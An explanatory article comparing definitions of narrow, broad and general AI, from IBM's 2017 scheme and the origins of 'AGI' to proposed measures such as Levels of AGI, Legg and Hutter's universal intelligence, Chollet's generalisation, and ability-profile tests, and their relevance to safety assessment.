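# Narrow, Broad and General AI: How the Lines Are Drawn and Whether They Matter for Safety

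## What the three labels mean and where they came from

Researchers, companies and governments often sort artificial intelligence (AI) systems by the range of tasks they can do. A narrow system does one task or a few closely related ones. A broad system does many tasks in several domains, though not everything people do with their minds. A general system, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), would match people across nearly all cognitive tasks, including, by most definitions, tasks nobody prepared it for.

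A chess engine is the standard example of narrow AI. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not book a flight or translate a menu. Present-day assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini are examples of broad AI. They can summarise a contract, describe a photograph and write working code without a separate program for each task. A general AI would be able to learn new jobs about as well as a capable person, so a firm could have it work in accounts one year and design drainage the next.

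### IBM's three-way scheme

Dario Gil's slide presentation *AI Frontiers* (2017) is an early and clear statement of the three-way split. Gil was then a vice president at IBM Research, and deep learning, the method of training layered networks on large amounts of data, had been booming for a few years. One slide listed translation, speech transcription, face recognition and object detection under the words "Specialized AI finally works!" The next slides were about what would follow specialised AI. Gil gave a single list of properties for each label. The table puts the range of tasks in one column and the other properties in another.

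| Label | Range of tasks | Other properties | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | Single task, single domain | Superhuman accuracy and speed for certain tasks | Emerging |
| Broad AI | Multi-task, multi-domain | Multimodal, distributed, explainable | Disruptive and pervasive |
| General AI | Cross-domain learning and reasoning | Broad autonomy | Revolutionary; 2050 and beyond |

The "other properties" column combines different kinds of properties. "Multimodal" describes a system's inputs and outputs, and means that it handles more than one kind of data, such as text and images. "Explainable" means that people can follow how the system reached an answer. A short list of rules for approving loans is explainable even though it does only one task, while developers struggle to explain how their own large language models do any of their many tasks. So explainability looks more like a feature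 IBM hoped to sell than a consequence of doing many tasks.

Autonomy is also a poor guide to how general a system is. An aircraft's autopilot can act for hours without anyone approving its steps, but it is narrow. An assistant that drafts emails on any subject but waits for a person to press "send" has a wide range and very little autonomy.

Breadth, performance and autonomy are separate quantities. Breadth is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a stated standard. Performance is how well it does a given task, usually compared with people. Autonomy is how much it does without a person directing or approving its steps. IBM's scheme varies all three at once, so a reader cannot tell from the label alone which of them has changed.

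IBM and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had just set up the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, with $240 million from IBM over ten years, and the lab went on to describe its own research using the same three labels as the slides. The trade publication Acceleration Economy printed descriptions of all three, apparently in the lab's wording, that differed from those in the slides. Broad AI now integrated several kinds of data, learned "more efficiently and flexibly" and worked across tasks and domains, with no mention of explainability. General AI now had "full" rather than "broad" autonomy. The same text described the 2050 date as little more than guesswork.

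### Where "artificial general intelligence" came from

The three-way split builds on an older two-way contrast. The physicist Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. The paper is about arms races between states that can automate their weapons factories, and Gubrud needed a name for software that could run such a factory without people.

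His definition covers systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. He added that they need not resemble the brain or be "conscious". He cared about whether the machine could take a person's place in running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle.

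The phrase got little attention for some years before others coined it again. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, report that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Legg suggested it as a title for a book that Ben Goertzel went on to edit with Cassio Pennachin. Goertzel's account differs slightly. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), he says he launched the term himself, through the book, after a discussion with several of its contributors, including Legg. Legg is one of Burnell's co-authors, so both accounts come from people who were involved. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, while Burnell and colleagues date it to 2007. They agree that the book spread the term, and Goertzel also credits a conference series that began in 2006.

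The book's definition differs from Gubrud's in a way that still causes trouble. It requires some self-understanding and "autonomous self-control", the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the systems "didn't know about at the time of their creation". Gubrud wanted a machine that could do the work, whereas Goertzel and Pennachin wanted one that could learn work nobody had foreseen. A system with a huge stock of ready-made skills and no capacity to learn might come close to meeting Gubrud's definition but fail to meet the book's.

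"Narrow AI" came into use as the opposite of "general AI". Goertzel describes a narrow system as one that works on a specific set of tasks and cannot carry what it has learned into very different contexts. If the context or goal changes even slightly, a person usually has to reprogram it. By his account, the founders of the field in the 1950s and 1960s mostly sought human-like general intelligence, yet until very recently every AI system in practical use was plainly narrow. That may be why there was little need for a middle term. The lack of one was starting to show by 2021, when AI100, Stanford University's long-running study of the field, described machine-learning methods as still far from fully general but becoming "more general". That wording fits a scale better than two separate categories.

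Large language models made it even harder to sort systems into narrow and general. Writing about the models of mid-2023, Goertzel still counted them as narrow, but conceded that they don't always look it, because their range is wide compared with any one person's. He proposed "closed-scope" as a better word than "narrow", since the models were limited to a subset of the tasks that people had already illustrated somewhere on the internet. Someone using IBM's vocabulary would have called the same models "broad".

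People are the usual standard for how general a "general" AI must be, but people have limits. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) begins with a thought experiment in which a company unveils an AI and invites the reader to test it. When the AI fails some tasks, its creators explain that it is human-level, and most people couldn't do those tasks either. The paper concludes that humans are not general intelligences, so "human-level AI" and "AGI" should not be synonyms. Goertzel accepts that human generality is limited, since no real system has unlimited generality. He prefers "human-capable" to "human-level", meaning at least as good as people in every major aspect of intelligence, because a machine that good would almost certainly be far beyond people in some of them.

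Companies have added their own definitions, and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects several. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which adds autonomy and performance as criteria and counts only tasks that someone pays for. The paper also cites press reports of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which AGI is achieved when OpenAI's systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. That threshold may be workable in a contract, but it has almost nothing to do with the range of tasks a system can do.

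### Weak, strong and super

Two other sets of labels sound like the narrow–general contrast, and writers often swap them in.

The distinction between weak and strong AI, which the philosopher John Searle drew in 1980, is about minds. The weak view is that a computer program is a useful tool for studying thought. The strong view is that a computer running the right program really has a mind and understands things as a person does. Searle rejected the strong view, but his argument doesn't limit what a machine can do. A system could do any job in the economy and still, in Searle's view, understand nothing. AGI would then exist even though strong AI was false.

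The vocabulary has still drifted. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building AGI, uses "weak AI" as another name for narrow AI. Google DeepMind researchers included Searle's definition when they reviewed nine definitions of AGI in 2023. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify AI systems, reports that they concluded that what matters is what a system can do, not the process behind it. That seems right for safety, at least as a starting point, because a wrong dose of medicine does the same damage whether or not the system that chose it understood the prescription.

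The other set is the popular list of narrow, general and super. Glenn uses it in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a submission to the United Nations. He argues that governments have drawn up principles for artificial narrow intelligence but have paid little attention to the starting conditions for AGI, which will determine whether artificial superintelligence benefits humanity. Moving from narrow to general widens the range of tasks, while moving from general to super keeps the range about the same and raises performance, since a common definition of superintelligence is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The difference matters because a system can outperform humans without being general, as Deep Blue did when it beat the best human chess player in the world. The list also has no place for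 today's assistants, which are much too broad to be called narrow and which many people would not call general.

*Keep the Future Human* fills that gap with several levels between narrow AI and superintelligence. The levels start with general-purpose AI, which people can adapt to various tasks, then move to AI at an average human level and AI that does most tasks at expert level with "significant but limited autonomy". The last is full AGI, which does roughly all intellectual work by itself. This scale is more detailed than the popular list, but performance and autonomy still increase together.

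### General-purpose AI is not AGI

The lowest of those rungs is general-purpose AI, the term official documents now use most. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a review of the science with expert advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It defines general-purpose AI as AI that can do many different tasks and is not limited to a single function or field. The report's opposite term is narrow AI, which does one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results, classifying animal species or playing chess.

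"General-purpose AI" is easily confused with "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). One news story, heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, explained general-purpose AI as "general artificial intelligence". But Bengio and colleagues define AGI separately, as a hypothetical model or system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. General-purpose AI already exists, and by their count at least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week. Its definition doesn't require a system to match human performance, so one that wrote mediocre summaries, code and poems would qualify. An AGI would be one kind of general-purpose AI.

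General-purpose AI isn't quite the same as broad AI either. Bengio and colleagues count chatbots, image generators, robot controllers and software agents as general-purpose. They also include AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, because users can adapt such models to related tasks, like predicting how proteins interact or designing small ring-shaped proteins. Under IBM's scheme, AlphaFold 3 would be "multi-task" but not "multi-domain", since these tasks all fall within one area of biology.

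### Models, tasks and risks

Which label fits an AI depends largely on whether the label describes a model or a system. Bengio and colleagues define a model as a program that turns inputs into outputs such as predictions or text, and a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat window, so that people can use it. The same model can therefore be part of both a general assistant and an airline's booking helper that refuses to discuss anything else. Burnell and colleagues favor testing the whole system, including its tools, because outsiders often can't separate the parts and because people use the whole system. They acknowledge that this awkwardly makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

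"Task" and "domain" are looser terms, with no natural boundaries. A task is a piece of work with some standard of success, such as translating a letter. A domain is a field of related tasks, such as law or chess. Translation can be counted as one task or as a separate task for each pair of languages, so the count can grow a hundredfold without any change to the system. A benchmark avoids this problem by setting a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks. This lets researchers compare systems, but only on the tasks its designers chose.

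The last two terms come from safety work in general. Bengio and colleagues define a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. A risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. For example, a wrong dose recommended by a hospital's software is a hazard, and the risk depends on how often it happens, whether a nurse catches it and what the drug does to the patient.

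None of the three labels indicates how likely a system is to cause harm or how severe that harm would be. A chess engine and an insulin pump's controller are both narrow, but only the controller can kill its user. An assistant that answers questions on every subject may do less harm in a year than a single-purpose program that approves loans. Breadth probably still makes a difference, because someone checking the chess engine can list nearly everything it will ever do, and nobody can do that for the assistant. What would a safety assessor do differently on learning which label applies?

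## Criteria for drawing the lines

Assessors need a way to decide whether a label applies before they can act on it. Researchers have proposed several criteria: how many tasks a system does well, how much it would achieve across every possible environment, how well it copes with situations nobody foresaw, and who does the work when it has to change. The same chatbot counts as an early form of AGI when judged by its range of tasks, but as mostly narrow when judged by who adapts it.

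### The range of tasks

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, reviews nine definitions of AGI and uses the review to build its own scheme. The scheme places systems on a grid, with rows for levels of performance and two columns for breadth, which the paper calls generality.

| Level | Standard | Examples in the narrow column | Examples in the general column |
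|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
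| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (this would be superintelligence) |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a system that writes English is compared with people who are literate and fluent in English. To earn a general rating, a system must reach the standard on most cognitive tasks, though it may do far better on some. "Levels of AGI" rated the chatbots, as of September 2023, Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, which put them at Level 1. The latest version, from September 2025, renames Level 4 (formerly "Virtuoso") but keeps the old placements. They are now badly out of date, since mathematics has become one of the leading assistants' strengths.

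The performance levels in "Levels of AGI" are fairly exact, but the paper doesn't always follow them. It rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, although the Expert level requires beating 90% of people who *can* draw.

The columns are much vaguer. The narrow column covers a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, the general column covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and there is no column between them. An office program that handles forty kinds of paperwork but can't learn another doesn't fit the general column, and it fits the narrow one poorly. Siri and Alexa are listed as narrow even though they set timers, play music and answer trivia questions. The language models of 2023 appear in both columns, as Competent Narrow AI for essays and simple code and as Emerging AGI overall.

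Morris and colleagues deliberately leave open which tasks count, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some, such as learning, are compulsory. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since individual people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent. Testers would keep adding tasks to the proposed test, so it would never be finished. Anyone could show that a system falls short by finding things that people can typically do and it can't, but showing that it qualifies would require judging that its remaining failures are too odd to matter. The grid still improves on IBM's scheme because it separates performance from breadth and puts autonomy on its own scale, but it has six steps for performance and only two for breadth.

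### Success in every possible environment

Picking tasks is awkward, and Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoided it by including all of them. They defined intelligence informally as an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned the phrase into a formula. (Legg later co-wrote "Levels of AGI".)

In their set-up an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent answers with an action. One of their examples is a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one, but a good learner would notice biased coins and change its guess. Legg and Hutter think nearly any game, problem or test can take this form. An agent's score is:

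Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning any rule that turns the history so far into a next action. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ (mu) is an environment, the rule that sets the probability of each observation and reward given what has happened so far.
- E is the set of all environments that have computable rules and never pay out more than 1 in total reward.
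- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- Υ(π) (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The measure adds up the agent's expected reward in every environment, giving less weight to environments that need longer programs to specify. Each extra bit of program halves the weight. The weights have to be uneven because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests rely on the same rule. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

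The weighting largely decides the result. Suppose the shortest program for a simple guessing game is 20 bits long and the shortest for chess is 1,000 bits. Both figures are invented, and the real one for chess is probably higher. Perfect play in the guessing game then adds 2^980 times (a number almost 300 digits long) as much to the score as perfect chess.

Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a trivial learner that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action. Nine times out of ten it picks the action with the best record, and otherwise it picks at random. The learner gets the higher score because it can exploit simple regularities in a huge number of environments, whereas Deep Blue can only play chess.

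That is the right answer if the aim is to measure breadth, but the breadth is over short programs, which have little to do with what people need done. Treating patients or drafting contracts would take very long programs to describe, so a system could become twice as good at both with no visible change in its score.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. Legg and Hutter defend the appeal by arguing that a test should reward sensible guessing. They imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and hands over each one if the player says "yes", except that a "yes" to the thirteenth will get the player shot. A dim player who says "no" at that point survives by luck. If simple environments carry more weight, sensible players do better on average. That seems a fair reason to give simple environments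 more weight, but a weaker reason to halve the weight with every bit, which Legg and Hutter defend as the natural choice because a bit has two possible values.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, either. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for an environment, a researcher would have to rule out every shorter program, and some of those run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones will, so researchers can only approximate K. K also depends on the programming language, or strictly on the "reference machine" that runs the programs. Switching machines changes K by at most the length of a translation program. Legg and Hutter expect this change to be small, but a difference of 30 bits would change an environment's weight by a factor of about a billion.

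### Coping with the unforeseen

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) objects to judging machines by their skill at tasks, however many tasks there are. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and could presumably learn other things. A chess program's skill isn't evidence that it could learn other things, because its developers may have put the skill there. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, they can make a program as skilled at a given task as they like.

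He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. The measure accounts for the range of tasks, how different they are from what the system has already encountered, how much knowledge it started with, and how much experience it needed. Suppose two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and end up translating Portuguese equally well, but one learned from ten thousand sentences and the other from ten billion. By this definition, the first is more intelligent.

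To sort systems, Chollet uses degrees of generalisation, the ability to handle situations unlike earlier ones:

- *None.* A noughts-and-crosses program that checks every possible game never meets anything uncertain.
- *Local.* The system handles new examples of a known task, as when an image classifier tells cats from dogs in photographs it hasn't seen.
- *Broad.* The system handles a whole category of related tasks without further human help, including situations its creators could not have foreseen. His examples are a car that can drive itself anywhere and a robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.
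- *Extreme.* The system handles entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything it has met, across many domains. Humans can do this, and possibly some other species.

In 2019, Chollet thought that arguably no AI system had reached the broad level. He used "broad" differently from IBM, since one domain was enough for him if it was as open-ended as driving.

Chollet's scale also depends on a distinction between what is new to the system and what is new to its developers as well. A self-driving car that has never encountered a roundabout might cross one safely because an engineer anticipated roundabouts and wrote a routine for them. Chollet calls success in situations new to the system "system-centric" generalisation, and success in situations new to both the system and its developers "developer-aware" generalisation. A test of many tasks doesn't measure developer-aware generalisation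 if developers can prepare for those tasks beforehand.

Solving problems unlike those in the training data is a better test of generality than a count of tasks, but it is hard to apply to present-day assistants. Their training data contains so much text that even the developers often can't say whether it included a given problem or a very similar one. An assistant that answers an obscure legal question may be reasoning from general principles or repeating a forum post, and you can't tell which from the answer alone.

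Hochreiter (2022), in *Toward a Broad AI*, also put adaptability at the centre. He criticised deep learning for needing too much data, transferring little knowledge between tasks and adjusting slowly when tasks change. In his view, a broad AI would do considerably better in knowledge transfer and interaction, adaptability and robustness, abstraction and advanced reasoning, and efficiency. In *Parameter Choice and Neuro-Symbolic Approaches for Deep Domain-Invariant Learning*, a thesis that Hochreiter supervised, Dinu (2024) listed things such a system should adapt to, including new customers, products, workflows and sensory inputs.

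This is a reasonable research agenda, but it has two problems as a criterion. Hochreiter's announcement gives no threshold for "considerably", and it describes broad AI as a system that can perform *any* cognitive task, which is what most other people mean by AGI. A developer who claims to have built "broad AI" in his sense is claiming far more than one who uses IBM's definition.

### Who does the adapting

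Legg and Hutter remark that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers stepped in. In 2021, AI100 similarly counted one family of learning methods as narrow partly because they needed so much human engineering. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, bases the whole definition on this need for human intervention. Under this definition, a system is narrow in a given setting if a person has to change its behaviour from outside whenever a change in the setting requires it.

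On this view, the number of tasks a system can do is irrelevant. Kriuk concludes that foundation models, the large pretrained models behind today's assistants, are "(mostly) narrow", because someone has to write the prompt, choose the documents the model can search or train it further. His missing stage between narrow and general AI is a system that performs well on many tasks without hyperparameters, which are settings that a person must tune. A typical hyperparameter is the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes with each batch of examples, but Kriuk uses the term more broadly to include prompts.

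He proposes an index from 0 to 1 to measure progress:

α = (1 − h / h_max) × ρ

Here h is the average number of settings that people must choose to apply the system to a task, h_max is the number for a hand-tuned specialist system, and ρ is the system's performance as a share of the specialist's. If the specialist needs 50 settings and a new system needs 5 while performing 90% as well, the index is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

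Kriuk admits that the index is crude and that developers could game it by fixing the settings during training. The index also gives the same score to very different systems. A system that needs no settings but performs at 40% of the specialist's level scores 0.4, as does one that needs 25 settings and performs at 80%. The score also depends on how someone counts settings, since a two-page prompt could count as one or as fifty. The book reports no experiments that might settle these questions.

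The treatment of prompts is the weakest part of Kriuk's definition. If a manager tells an AI assistant to answer customers in French from now on, the instruction counts as human tuning. If she told an employee the same thing, nobody would say she had reconfigured him, and most people would take his compliance as a sign of flexibility. Kriuk also lists learning from the prompt among the ways a system can reconfigure itself, so it's unclear whether the assistant's response counts as human tuning or self-reconfiguration.

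The criterion seems to measure independence more than breadth. Kriuk makes the same point by separating flexibility, a system's range, from adaptivity, its autonomy within that range. His example of a system that is adaptive but not general is a self-tuning solver for one type of equation. By this criterion, the solver would be less narrow than an assistant that can discuss any subject, even though it would only choose its own step sizes.

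### Whether people are general

Most of these criteria use people as a reference point, and two papers from early 2026 object to this for different reasons. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that human intelligence is itself specialised. Evolution shaped people for survival in the physical world, so walking feels easy and chess feels hard, although walking is much harder for a computer. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but a modern programmer can fairly easily write a program that beats him. On their account, Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it, and people overlook this because they can't perceive their own blind spots. *Human ≠ AGI* had already distinguished human-level AI from AGI in 2020, but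 this argument applies even to skills that people are proud of.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected to the argument in December 2025. They said it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough time or memory, so even if the brain could in principle compute anything, a real person handles only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

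They are right about real people, but the same limits apply to every machine, so by their reasoning nothing is general and the word can't be used to classify systems. Their appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem has a similar weakness. Under the theorem, no learning method beats the others on average over all possible problems, but this assumes that every problem counts equally. Legg and Hutter designed their weighting to drop that assumption.

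*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines AGI relative to a stated family of tasks, a probability distribution over them (how often each comes up), a measure of performance, and a budget of time and computing. Its first theorem is that the same system can count as general under one distribution and fail under another. The proof takes a task the system does well and one it does badly, then puts all the probability on the first, and then all of it on the second. The result is close to obvious, but it is useful because people who announce that a system "is AGI" rarely name the mix of tasks they have in mind.

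His second theorem concerns small changes in the mix of tasks. Suppose a general system may fail on at most 5% of tasks, and one system passes them all. If a task it can't do replaces 6% of the mix, it no longer qualifies. Majumdar describes such changes as arbitrarily small, but his proof only covers changes larger than the tolerated failure rate. A smaller change can disqualify a system that already fails on some tasks. If it fails on 3%, replacing a little over 2% of the mix with a task it can't do is enough. A further theorem shows that if no distribution is specified and a guarantee has to hold for every possible mix, it can be no stronger than the system's performance on its worst task.

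The natural reply to both papers is that "general" can mean general over human tasks. Chollet uses "generality" for extreme generalisation within the range of human experience, and concedes that this is general only "in a limited sense". Goldfeder and colleagues call that a contradiction in terms, but it seems closer to ordinary usage. A general hospital, for example, treats many kinds of illness, but only in humans.

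Even with this reply, someone still has to specify which people and which tasks to use. Majumdar points out that people differ in education, culture and available tools. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans in a comparison may use tools, and note that a self-driving car might fairly be compared with a driver who has modern driver-assistance features. The human range also excludes some important abilities. No human can work out a protein's structure as AlphaFold does, so a list of human tasks could omit one of the most consequential things AI has done.

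Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to beat people at anything they do and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. But they don't define "useful", so it's still unclear which tasks count.

### Four systems compared

The table applies all four criteria to a chess engine (Stockfish), a protein-structure predictor (AlphaFold), a driverless taxi and a current assistant. The taxi is an idealised one that can drive anywhere a person could, because Chollet discusses that case, as do Morris and colleagues. Robotaxis so far run only in areas their operators have chosen. Some verdicts come from the sources, and the rest apply the sources' definitions to systems not rated there.

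| System | Range of tasks | Success in every environment | Coping with the unforeseen | Who does the adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Narrow, superhuman | Very low | Local | People: narrow |
| Protein-structure predictor | Narrow, superhuman | Very low | Local | People: narrow |
| Driverless taxi | Narrow, exceptional or superhuman | Low | Broad | People, when traffic laws change: narrow |
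| Current assistant | General, level unsettled | Probably the highest of the four | Broad or better, if the tasks are really new | Mostly people: mostly narrow |

The chess engine gets the same classification under every criterion. It has to evaluate new positions, because there are far too many to check them all, but they are always positions in the same game. AlphaFold gets the same classification for much the same reason. Its status is more contentious outside the table, since Bengio and colleagues count its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose.

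Morris and colleagues would call a self-driving taxi narrow however well it drives, because they treat driving as one clearly scoped task. Chollet would call it broad, because nobody can list in advance everything that can happen on a road. Chollet's classification is more informative for safety. The taxi will eventually meet a loose horse or a police officer waving it the wrong way down a one-way street, and calling it narrow could give an assessor false confidence that the tests have covered everything.

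The assistant gets the most contradictory verdicts, general in the column on what it can do and mostly narrow in the column on who changes it. Both can be true because the columns use different criteria. An assessor who wants to know how people might misuse the assistant needs to look at its range of tasks. One who worries that it might behave differently after the tests should look at who adapts it, and on that criterion "mostly narrow" is reassuring. Kriuk observes that regulators in medicine and transport can put limits on a narrow system's error rate because its behaviour stays fixed once people have configured it. If people make every change, they can also repeat the tests each time.

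## Measuring how broad a system is

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived", after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

Researchers have proposed many ways to measure breadth. Some test a list of abilities and add up the results, while others refuse to add them up. A third group looks at whether scores on different tests rise and fall together, because if they do, a few tests can stand in for many.

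### Adding up abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard for AGI at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognitive abilities that psychologists developed from over a century of test results. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as working memory, and divides those into narrow ones, such as remembering a short list of words. The paper scores ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and a system that passes everything scores 100%, which counts as AGI.

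| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around the available flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put four nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
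| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user discussed yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Match a shape with a rotated copy | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy out as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

These scores date from October 2025. The project's website still listed only those two models in August 2026, so no current assistant has an official total, and 57% is probably well out of date.

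The total does measure breadth in one important respect, because each ability has a ceiling. A model that can prove new theorems gets the same 10% for mathematics as one that can handle school algebra and calculus, so extra mathematical skill can't make up for an inability to process sound. A system as specialized as AlphaFold would score close to zero.

The weights within the ten headings look more arbitrary. Transcribing speech is worth 4% of the total. Working out an unstated rule from feedback is worth 1%, the same as judging music, though it is about as close as the list gets to Chollet's idea of intelligence as learning rather than stored skill. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weightings could be reasonable. They also supply task descriptions rather than a fixed set of questions, and have people grade systems by hand. That makes the test harder to train for, but two careful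 graders could reach different totals.

### What an average can conceal

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a system that scores 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage, and say it would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole capability profile along with the total score.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, thinks the total itself needs changing. Adding scores up assumes that strength in one ability can compensate for weakness in another. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages, the generalised means:

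M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on the n abilities, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the scores' product. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more, and as p falls towards minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score.

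A system that scores 0.60 on all ten abilities has the same ordinary average, 0.60, as one that scores 0.74 on eight of them and 0.04 on the other two. The geometric mean is 0.60 for the even system, but for the uneven one it is (0.74⁸ × 0.04²)^(1/10), or about 0.41. The harmonic mean is 0.60 for the even system and 0.16 for the uneven one.

Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's total from 58%, one point above the published figure, to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. When he applied the method to 17 ordinary benchmarks and four newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, he again found gaps that the plain average did not show.

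The objection to plain averaging is sound, but the replacement numbers depend heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so he replaces every zero with a tiny positive number, about one in a million, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. If he had used 1% as the smallest possible score, a difference nobody can measure in a memory score, the geometric mean would have been about 39% and the headline figure about 36% instead of 24%.

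The result also depends on how finely testers divide the abilities. GPT-5's 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning is an average over five narrower skills, one of which it failed completely. The geometric mean of those five is 5% without the official weights and 19% with them. Almost any system, and perhaps almost any person, would score close to zero if testers divided the abilities finely enough.

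Fourati supports the 24% by pointing out that it is close to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak support because the percentages measure different things, and how closely they match depends on how hard the puzzles are.

No single value of p suits every system, because the best average depends on how often real tasks need several abilities at once. An assistant that can't hear can still do nearly all the written work in an office, so the ordinary average describes it better. The low averages are more accurate for an assistant that forgets everything overnight, since it will struggle with any project that lasts a week, however good its mathematics.

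### Profiles without a total

Google DeepMind's framework from March 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, avoids the choice by having no total. Burnell and colleagues also list ten abilities, which they call faculties:

- Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint.
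- Two combine the others: problem solving and social cognition.

The two lists of ten overlap only partly. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the score, while Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware. The older Hendrycks list has no heading for metacognition and spreads social skills across several headings. Both teams drew on decades of psychology, so the differences suggest that psychologists have no settled way to divide the mind into abilities.

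In the first of three stages of testing, the tester gives the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be held out, meaning the developers have never seen them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in difficulty and format, since a system may do well on multiple-choice questions for reasons unrelated to the faculty being tested.

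Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, the tester works out what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty, and plots the ten results with their margins of error.

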